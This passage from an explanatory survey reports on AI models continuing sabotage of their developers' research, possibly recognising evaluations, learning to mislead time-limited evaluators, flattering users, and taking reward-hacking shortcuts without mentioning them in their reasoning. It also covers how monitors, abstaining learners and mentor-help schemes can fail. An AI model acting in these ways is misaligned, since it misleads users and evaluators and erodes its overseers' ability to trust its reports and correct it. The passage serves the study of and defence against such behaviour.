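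The task is harder to disguise, because testing whether a model would sabotage its developers' research means giving it an opportunity to do so, and convenient opportunities for sabotage are unusual in ordinary work. In one set of tests, AISI gave models the record of a task in which an AI had already started sabotaging the work, and let them continue. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. The tests evidently still reveal some bad behaviour. But the zero for Opus 4.7 could mean either that it would not continue sabotage in real use or that it recognised the tests more often. AISI advises caution in interpreting the results because evaluation awareness is increasing.

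Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could also measure other tendencies that evaluation awareness would otherwise hide. For example, developers might train one copy of a model on documents in which a certain kind of task is always a test, and another on documents in which it is always real work, then compare how the two copies behave on such tasks. The comparison would work even if every prompt looked like a test to the original model, provided the second copy came to believe the work was real.

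## Human approval and actual benefit in AI assistants

A program or another model usually grades coding tasks, but the person asking for help often grades a conversational assistant. Developers collect thumbs up, choices between two answers and paid evaluators' judgments, then train the assistant to get more favorable ratings. These ratings all measure approval, so checking whether an answer was correct or helped the user requires a separate measurement, which researchers have made in several cases since 2024.

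### Evaluators with three minutes to decide

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually train another model to predict them and use its predictions as the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing.

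The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In the second, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

The evaluators had less time, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Most of the 35 people who judged the questions were teachers, writers, editors or students. The ten who judged the programs were students with Python experience, who could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

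Wen and colleagues trained small models, with about seven billion parameters, using three rewards. One came from a model of people's verdicts on this kind of question, and another from a model of ordinary chatbot users' preferences. The third, used for programs, was for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests for each program.

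| Reward in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted verdicts on the questions | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passing the two simplest program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

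Correctness barely rose in any of the three runs. Guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time, so after the first kind of training the evaluators did worse than guessing. The last column covers only tasks the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of its mistakes cannot easily explain the increase.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain their mistakes either. Those programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them hard to read, so evaluators relied on tests. Incorrect programs from the trained model could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though training had used different tests. In one example, the evaluators' tests revealed errors only in the original model's program, although it passed 58.3 per cent of the full test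 set and the trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general. The result also fits the theorem of Friedl and colleagues on learnable mistakes, since the evaluators' errors were predictable enough for a model to exploit, whether or not it had a concept of evaluators.

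These models are very weak by the standards of 2026, and the experiment did not test evaluators with more skill or more time. Looking inside the model may not settle the matter either. A detector that read a model's activations had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF.

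### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company started to withdraw it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong. *Sycophancy* is the usual term for flattering users or agreeing with them too much.

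The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not report how much each change contributed.

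Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour and ability generally showed good results, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the new version because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

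The A/B test could hardly have led to a different decision, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all closely related to the new reward. A model that had learned to please users would do well on all of these measures, and testing ten times as many users would only have measured their approval more precisely. With existing technology and ordinary inputs, a tester could have exposed the problem by writing to the model as someone about to do something rash, then having someone else judge the reply.

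OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and it committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgment even when the metrics look good. The second change may matter more, because expert testers can notice problems that nobody has yet thought to test for. But their concerns are easy to overrule, as happened in April, and testers who often objected to harmless changes would soon lose influence.

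Developers could also look for the problem before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use concepts extracted from a language model's activations to compare the preferred and rejected answers in a training dataset. They use a statistical test to find concepts that are more common in one group than the other. They found that Dolci, a widely used open dataset, encouraged sycophancy and weakened the model's safeguards.

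People can then choose which concepts the training should not reward. One way to stop rewarding a concept is to replace the reward *r* with *r* − λ*s*, where *s* measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept and λ sets the size of the correction. In one experiment, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in 5 per cent of the training data. Corrections of this kind substantially reduced how much the model learned those traits, though the effect varied with the trait and the method.

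This is more than an input-only test, but it still could not separate soundness from flattery if the two were completely correlated. If every preferred answer were both sound and flattering, and every rejected answer were neither, correcting for flattery would also remove the reward for soundness.

### Flattered users and their conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured in the same experiments what users thought of an assistant and how it affected them. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven language models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average.

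They then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. Half of these versions had instructions to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other half to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

| What participants reported after the conversation | Flattering version compared with critical version |
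|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | 13% higher |
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 10% lower |

A developer who collected only the data in the first two rows would have released the flattering version. Asking users whether the assistant was biased would not have helped much, because participants in the two groups mentioned its objectivity or fairness about equally often.

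Willingness to apologise is only an intention, but the later version in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports a measure a little closer to behaviour. In two other experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of the disputes from the forum, read an AI's reply and wrote a message to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of messages after a critical reply and 50 per cent after a flattering one. In one of these experiments, some participants were told that a human had written the reply. They trusted it more, but its effect on their judgment was about the same.

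Two features of the design make it hard to say how much harm the flattery did. First, the study compared the flattering AI with one that told people they were wrong, so some of the difference may come from the second AI's criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. Second, nobody established who had been at fault in the disputes people discussed in the live conversations. Someone whose friend had treated them badly might be better off not apologising. The forum disputes partly avoid this problem because a crowd of users had judged them.

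### Three weeks of advice

Harm that builds up slowly cannot be seen in a single conversation. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal matters, mostly situations in which they had done or were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. A second step removed any praise or agreement left in the neutral AI's replies, which gave the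 experiment the comparison that Cheng and colleagues had lacked.

After each conversation, people who used the flattering AI felt better understood than those who used the neutral one, found the advice more helpful and were more inclined to follow it. But over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group). They also came closer to treating the AI as an alternative to friends and family for advice.

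The 0.19-point gap is small, and the study measured many other outcomes. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed this outcome in advance as exploratory, though the gap remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Compared with the neutral AI, the flattering one had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others, how well other people seemed to understand them, their intellectual humility, or their emotional well-being. The experiment is good evidence that flattery wins approval, but weaker evidence that several weeks of it does harm.

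In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up combines these judgments, so a developer who sees only that rating cannot tell which it reflects.

Longer studies are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. However, the study did not randomly assign chatbot use, so people who were already losing touch with friends may have turned to chatbots for that reason. Nearly two thirds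 of the original group also did not answer the second survey.

Later measurements can also favour the AI. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup. Among the 173 who answered a month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the chatbot group and 7.26 in the control group. This advantage was smaller than after a week. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial of a well-being app, found that users' sense of belonging improved while the control group's stayed about the same. Users may well have liked these tools too. Approval and benefit often go together, which makes it tempting to train on approval.

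### Training that taught a model to keep quiet

What a model writes can also diverge from what it does. Developers read a model's written reasoning partly to catch shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If they try to discourage shortcuts by penalizing reasoning that mentions them, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

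In a small Google training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, the model increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them. The run did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

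Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and their number grew by the same 26 per cent as the features that accompany them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

Under these assumptions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadruples, but someone who only counted suspicious words in the reasoning would think the problem had shrunk by more than half.

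In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. The discovery depended on examining the solutions for features associated with shortcuts. Both measurements would have missed a shortcut that had none of those features and wasn't mentioned in the reasoning.

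### How many cases nobody has noticed

In all these cases, two concepts that people had treated as interchangeable turned out to differ. The concepts were not completely correlated beforehand, but testers could miss the difference for various reasons.

| Case | Where the two concepts already differed | What a tester needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with a time limit | On the 31 to 43% of answers they misjudged before RLHF | Verdicts from people with more time, or a full set of program tests |
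| The GPT-4o update | On messages from users about to do something unwise | A decision to test for sycophancy |
| Flattery in one conversation | On disputes in which the user was in the wrong | Questions about the dispute as well as the AI |
| Flattery over three weeks | Not yet visible after the first conversation | Time, and a comparison group |
| Google's training run | On the 11.2% of shortcuts that the model did not mention at the start | An examination of the solutions |

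The three-week experiment comes closest to complete correlation. After the first conversation, the inputs were available but the later outcome had not happened yet, as with the savings plan on the day the user rates it. In the other cases, testers could have found the difference at the time, although with GPT-4o they did not look for it.

These cases give some support to the sceptic who doubts that complete correlation often occurs in language models. But they are a biased sample, because each became known through a second measurement. A proxy that agrees with the intended concept on every available input cannot be included until something separates the two. Even an ordinary proxy will be missing if nobody makes the extra measurement, or if a company makes it and does not publish the result.

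A list of known cases in which human approval and actual benefit diverge cannot be used to estimate how often a proxy goes unnoticed, because it doesn't show what fraction of cases researchers find. Five known cases could be all there are, if researchers find every one, or five out of about 500, if they find one in a hundred.

To get a better estimate, researchers would have to choose assistants and kinds of advice at random, measure what happened to the users, and publish the results whether or not they found a problem. Wen and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by checking answers to a random sample of questions. Doing this for financial or medical advice would be much more expensive, and the results of a savings plan recommended today would not be known until 2032.

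## What monitoring can do once a separating input arrives

Developers who cannot tell before release whether an assistant follows approval or benefit can keep checking afterwards. A monitor can store both concepts as candidates and compare their outputs on each new input. It can detect a difference without determining which output is right, and then leave the decision to a person.

### Keeping and discarding candidates

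Suppose a monitor sorts new HappyFaces images, and three rules fit every labelled image: sort by expression, by the written word, or by background brightness. As long as the remaining rules agree, the monitor gives their shared answer. When they differ, it sends the image to a person to label and discards every rule that got it wrong.

| New image | Expression | Word | Brightness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
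| Smiling, HAPPY, bright | Happy | Happy | Happy | The monitor answers "happy" |
| Smiling, SAD, bright | Happy | Sad | Happy | The person answers "happy", and the monitor drops the word rule |
| Not smiling, SAD, bright | Sad | – | Happy | The person answers "sad", and the monitor drops the brightness rule |
| Smiling, SAD, dark | Happy | – | – | The monitor answers "happy" |

Disagreement methods such as ACE can supply the candidates. Daniels and colleagues suggest that users could also keep all of them and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

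A monitor that asks a person whenever the remaining candidates disagree never gives a wrong answer, provided the intended concept is among the candidates and the person is always right. Each question removes at least one candidate, so a million candidates need at most 999,999 questions, which may be far too many. The monitor could instead follow the majority of the remaining candidates and learn the right answer after each input. Every mistake would remove at least half of them, so it would make at most 19 mistakes.

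With infinitely many candidates, there may be no limit to the number of separating inputs. Suppose the right rule is "yes" up to some point between 0 and 1 and "no" beyond it, and monitoring has shown that 0.2 is a "yes" and 0.8 is a "no". The next input can fall between these two, where the remaining candidates disagree. Its label narrows the gap, but every later input can still fall inside it.

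### Guarantees for a learner that may abstain

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) get around this by giving the learner a batch of unlabelled new inputs in advance. Their method, Rejectron, first fits a classifier to the labelled examples. It then searches for another rule that agrees with the classifier on those examples but differs from it on a sizeable share of the new inputs. Rejectron abstains wherever the two differ, and repeats the search until it finds no such rule.

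To prove this, suppose the classifier were still wrong on a sizeable share of the new inputs it answers. The correct rule would then agree with it on the labelled examples and disagree on those inputs, so the search would not have stopped.

This requires the correct rule to belong to a known set of rules and to stay the same when conditions change. The size of the guarantee depends on the set's *VC dimension*, *V*, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For rules that answer "yes" inside one interval on a line, *V* is 2, because no single interval can include two points and leave out a third between them. With *n* labelled examples, *n* unlabelled ones and a chance *d* of failure, let

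*e* = √(8*V* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/*d*)/*n*.

Rejectron then gives wrong answers on at most a fraction 2*e* of new inputs and abstains on at most a fraction *e* of inputs like the old ones. For intervals, with a million examples of each kind and *d* = 0.05, these limits are about 3.1 and 1.5 per cent.

The error limit is a share of all new inputs, including those on which the method abstains. If it abstained on 95 of 100 inputs, three of its five answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

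There is no fixed limit on how many new inputs Rejectron may abstain on. If approval and benefit are both in the set, never disagree on old inputs and disagree on 30 per cent of new ones, it has to abstain on roughly 27 per cent or more of the new inputs. If the new inputs have nothing in common with the old, it may abstain on all of them. It can also abstain more often for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method to classify people's gender from photographs, for example, because a classifier trained mostly on light-skinned faces might abstain mostly on dark-skinned ones. They recommend collecting more varied data instead.

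Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a learner that must accept or reject the whole batch of new inputs. If it accepts, its classifier must, with high probability, have a low error rate on those inputs. If the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, the learner must accept with high probability. Without the second requirement, a learner could satisfy the first by rejecting everything.

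One method suits a rule that adds up weighted features and answers "yes" when the sum is above a cut-off. If the labelled data show that the cut-off lies between 0.69 and 0.71, only inputs whose sums fall in that range are in doubt, and the learner accepts a new batch if it contains few of them. Another method compares the averages of the features, and of their products, in the old and new data.

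These methods run efficiently for several kinds of rule, including decision trees, but only when the training inputs follow a simple known distribution such as a bell curve. For some other sets of rules, Klivans and colleagues prove that the running time grows exponentially with the number of features. The learner can also reject a batch whose changes are harmless. If 30 per cent of a batch are questions about savings on which the candidates differ, rejecting the batch also refuses the other 70 per cent.

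Abstaining input by input therefore wastes less when few cases are doubtful, but its guarantee is weaker when no candidate is exactly right. If the best rule is wrong on 1 per cent of both old and new inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, ignoring constant factors, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions much below 10 per cent, the square root of the best rule's error rate. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) achieves this rate for several kinds of rule. For whole batches, the corresponding error limit is proportional to the best rule's error, or about 2 per cent here. A guarantee for single inputs also implies one for batches, and *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) connects the two models more closely.

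A deployed assistant usually receives its inputs one at a time. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) models this as a stream of ordinary inputs into which an adversary can insert any others. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label. Abstaining is penalized only on ordinary inputs. In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) show that a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can keep its mistakes to the order of *V* ln *T* over *T* inputs. If it does not know the distribution and the adversary fixes its plan in advance, the rate that balances mistakes and abstentions is about √(*VT*). With *V* at 10 and a million inputs, these come to about 140 and 3,200, ignoring constant factors. Their results also cover learners that never see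 the labels of inputs they abstain on.

### Acting while the candidates are tied

Sometimes a system has to act before anyone can know which candidate is right. Suppose an AI was trained on videos of happy people. One candidate reward, *R*₁, counts happy people, and another, *R*₂, counts videos of happy people. Armstrong proposes that the AI could maximise a conservative mix of the two, such as log(*R*₁) + log(*R*₂).

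If the AI has ten units to allocate, and each unit adds one to the reward it goes towards, the possible splits include the following.

| Units for happy people | Units for videos | *R*₁ + *R*₂ | ln(*R*₁) + ln(*R*₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −∞ |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.22 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | −∞ |

The plain sum is the same for every split, so maximizing it would allow the AI to spend everything on videos. The sum of logarithms is highest when each gets five units. If the developers wanted happy people, the five units spent on videos are wasted, but people still get half of what they could have had.

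The logarithms also keep the whole budget from going to a proxy that is easy to increase. If one unit could make one person happy or produce 1,000 videos, maximising the plain sum would put all ten units into videos. Maximising the logarithmic mix would still put five into each, because multiplying *R*₂ by 1,000 only adds the same constant to every row.

Splitting the budget is wasteful if the AI can wait. If a person could settle the question tomorrow, the AI could keep all ten units until then and spend them on the right goal. Sometimes it can also satisfy both candidate goals at once. An agent in CoinRun, for example, can collect the coin on its way to the right-hand end of the level.

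The mix depends on which candidates are in the set. Adding a near-copy of the video reward would reduce the share for happy people from 5 units to 3.3, and with 100 competing candidates the share would be 0.1. The formula also requires every reward to be positive, so someone has to decide what counts as zero. The mix protects only what at least one candidate rewards, so if the developers also cared about people's freedom, neither *R*₁ nor *R*₂ would stop the AI from making people happy by force.

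### Missing candidates

Suppose an assistant has learned to give whatever advice keeps the user talking, but its monitor has only two candidates for what the assistant learned to pursue, the user's approval and the user's benefit. A user asks about a mole that has changed shape. Both candidates favour a short answer telling the user to see a doctor this week, but the assistant starts a long, friendly conversation about skin care. A monitor that only compares its candidates with each other would find no disagreement. If it also compared them with the assistant's own answer, as Rejectron does, it could catch the problem even though keeping the user talking was not one of its candidates.

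The monitor needs the intended concept to be among the candidates it compares. In Ben-David and colleagues' example of odd and even numbers, the cut-offs that fit the labelled odd numbers can disagree only about 0. They all answer "no" for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where the right answer is "yes", so the monitor gets all five wrong without abstaining.

Adding candidates makes this less likely but causes more abstentions. If the set contained every possible rule, at least two would disagree on any new input, so the monitor would always abstain. A neural network with a billion adjustable weights can have a VC dimension of a billion or more. By the formula above, bringing *e* down to 10 per cent for such a network would take about 25 trillion labelled examples. A useful monitor therefore has to leave most rules out, and choosing which ones again requires an inductive bias.

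### Wrong answers from the person

Discarding candidates can do more harm than good when the person cannot tell which answer is right. Suppose a monitor for the SmartVault keeps both the direct translator and the human simulator. The two give different answers about the theft behind the screen, so the monitor passes the question to the owner, who watches the forecast video and answers that the diamond is safe. The monitor then discards the direct translator and will not raise an alarm for later thefts of this kind.

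Monitoring could reduce a candidate's weight instead of removing the candidate. If each conflict with the person's answer cut the candidate's current weight by a tenth, a single mistake by the person would have little effect. But if the same trick fooled the person every time, the truthful reporter would have less than 1 per cent of its original weight after 44 conflicts.

The vault can refuse any plan on which the reporters differ, even if nobody ever learns which one is correct. It would be safer to discard a candidate reporter only when someone can check the answer independently, but the monitor might then have to refuse many good plans indefinitely.

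It may be hard to ask a person which concept was intended. An image classifier can display the picture on which its candidate concepts differ, but two abstract concepts inside a large model may diverge in a situation that has no simple picture or description. The AI could explain the conflict, but the person would then be relying on the system under examination.

### A first mistake that nobody can undo

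A monitor compares its candidate concepts before the system acts, so if it has the right ones, it can stop even the first harmful action. If only the outcome reveals the difference, the warning may come too late. An assistant that recommended 1,000 bad savings plans a day would have recommended about 2.2 million by the time the first one failed six years later.

Most learning theory assumes that later successes can make up for early mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop this assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, an agent either acts or asks a *mentor*, who demonstrates what to do. The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding disaster at each step. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance at each step would avoid disaster for 1,000 steps only 37 per cent of the time.

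An agent that asks a mentor about a shrinking share of its inputs is almost certain to cause a disaster in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. This is true even if an action that is safe for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. The proof divides a line into many sections, each with its own safe action. With 10,000 sections, a million inputs and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question. The agent guesses wrong in about half of those, which affects roughly 450,000 inputs. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.0025 per cent, but the agent's chance of avoiding disaster throughout is about 0.001 per cent.

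The result changes if the mentor's behaviour comes from a known set of rules simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a weight for each rule and lowers it when the rule conflicts with a demonstration. It also asks for help whenever an input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor demonstrated the action the agent is about to take. Over time, the agent's extra risk of disaster compared with the mentor and the share of inputs on which it asks for help both approach zero.

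How fast they do so depends on how many numbers it takes to describe an input. The table applies the paper's growth rates to a million inputs, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers describing each input | Extra risk of disaster | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

Describing an assistant's inputs takes far more than ten numbers, so the theorem guarantees little for it over any realistic period. The assumption about similar inputs is also demanding, because two requests for a savings plan may use nearly the same words but need opposite advice, and the measure of similarity must already treat them as different. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would have recommended the bad plan, an agent that learned to recommend it would count as a success.

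### Inputs that the system chooses itself

A system's actions partly determine which inputs its monitor receives. An assistant that steers users away from questions about money will produce few inputs on which approval and benefit differ, so the monitoring record will appear to show no problems, and there will be little evidence of which concept the assistant learned.

A search for good plans can also select a harmful one, even if the monitor rarely makes mistakes. If a method guarantees wrong answers on at most 1 per cent of a million plans, the monitor could still accept 10,000 harmful ones. The guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues covers inputs chosen by an adversary who knows the classifier, but it limits how many answers are wrong, not which accepted plans the system carries out.

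Actions can also lead to situations that an agent cannot leave. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward ("Heaven") and the other to permanently low reward ("Hell"). Without help, an agent cannot tell which is which. Some earlier measures of performance are based only on an agent's choices in the situations it reaches. An agent in Hell scores perfectly on such a measure because all its remaining options are equally bad.

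Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. They prove that an agent that can ask for help can approach the mentor's average reward while asking less and less often. This holds even if the agent never sees the same situation twice and nobody resets it. The proof again assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations.

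An agent can also use disagreement among its models of the mentor to decide when to ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that underestimates the probability of each action by taking the lowest figure from its leading models, and asks for help the rest of the time. Suppose one leading model gives a probability of 0.7 that the mentor would brake and 0.3 that the mentor would steer, while another gives 0.5 to each. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.5, steers with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. As the models come to agree, it asks less often.

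According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), the cubes of these probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The imitator therefore can't keep asking 10 per cent of the time forever, because each such step adds 0.001 to the sum. The paper recommends this kind of imitator as a baseline for a reward-maximising system, which might otherwise exploit unusual actions that an ordinary imitator had not confidently ruled out. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves a related result, that an agent planning with only its most probable models of the world eventually performs at least as well as its mentor. These results require the true model to be among the candidates.

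### Whether a cautious reporter could be extended without limit

Ideally, developers would have a general procedure that finds a human concept inside a predictor and applies it safely to cases that people cannot judge. This task is called *automated ontology identification*. There is an argument that no such procedure exists, because even a modest version would lead to one that seems too powerful.

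Suppose people can label every plan that uses only one of the SmartVault's moving parts. The procedure uses these labels to produce a reporter that is both cautious and helpful. A cautious reporter never answers "yes, the diamond is safe" when the diamond is gone, though it may wrongly answer "no". A helpful reporter correctly answers "yes" for at least one plan outside the labelled set.

Developers could add that plan to the labelled set, train a new predictor, perhaps with different sensors, and run the procedure again. Since each reporter is cautious, a plan is safe if any of them answers "yes". If the procedure can always add one more case, it can stop only when no cases are left to add, and the reporters together would then answer every case correctly.

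It would be surprising if a procedure could extend concepts correctly to new inputs from a few labels for simple cases, because people sometimes have to revise a concept when they meet something new, and how they revise it depends on what they care about. Suppose a surgeon could turn a dog into its exact mirror image. Its organs would all work, but it would starve because its body could not use ordinary food. A diamond turned into its mirror image would still be the owner's diamond. To extend both "healthy dog" and "diamond in the vault" correctly, a procedure would need information about why the change matters for one and not for the other, and the labels do not seem to contain it.

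One reply is that a reporter could keep learning new cases forever without covering them all. For example, it could learn to ignore one idle second at the end of a plan, then two, then three, adding cases every round without ever learning about a new kind of theft. The argument therefore needs a stronger assumption, such as each round settling half of the remaining cases. Twenty rounds would then leave fewer than one in a million of the original cases unsettled.

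Real reporters would also make mistakes. If each round had a 99 per cent chance of adding only correct labels, the chance that all 100 rounds did so would be 37 per cent. Developers could require two reporters with different sensors to agree, which would reduce a 1 per cent error rate to 0.01 per cent if their errors were independent. A trick that fooled both would remove this benefit.

Another reply is that the argument shifts from questions that have a definite answer in every case under discussion to cases where the answer depends on people's values, and then presents it as strange that the procedure can handle those cases. A reporter could be useful without covering them, since many plans leave the diamond unambiguously in the vault even though no person could work that out. But the reporter would have to recognise which cases have a definite answer, and the example of the mirror-image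 dog suggests that this can also depend on what people value.

Nobody has turned the argument into a proof of impossibility. It counts against a procedure that can always extend a fixed set of labels by one more case, but a monitor that abstains when its candidates disagree doesn't have to do that. If the intended concept is among the candidates, every answer the monitor gives matches it, and the monitor may answer many cases that people have not labelled. Adding those answers to the labelled data would not let it answer any more cases, because all the remaining candidates already agree on them. To settle the other cases, the monitor needs a label from someone who knows the answer or some other reason to drop a candidate.
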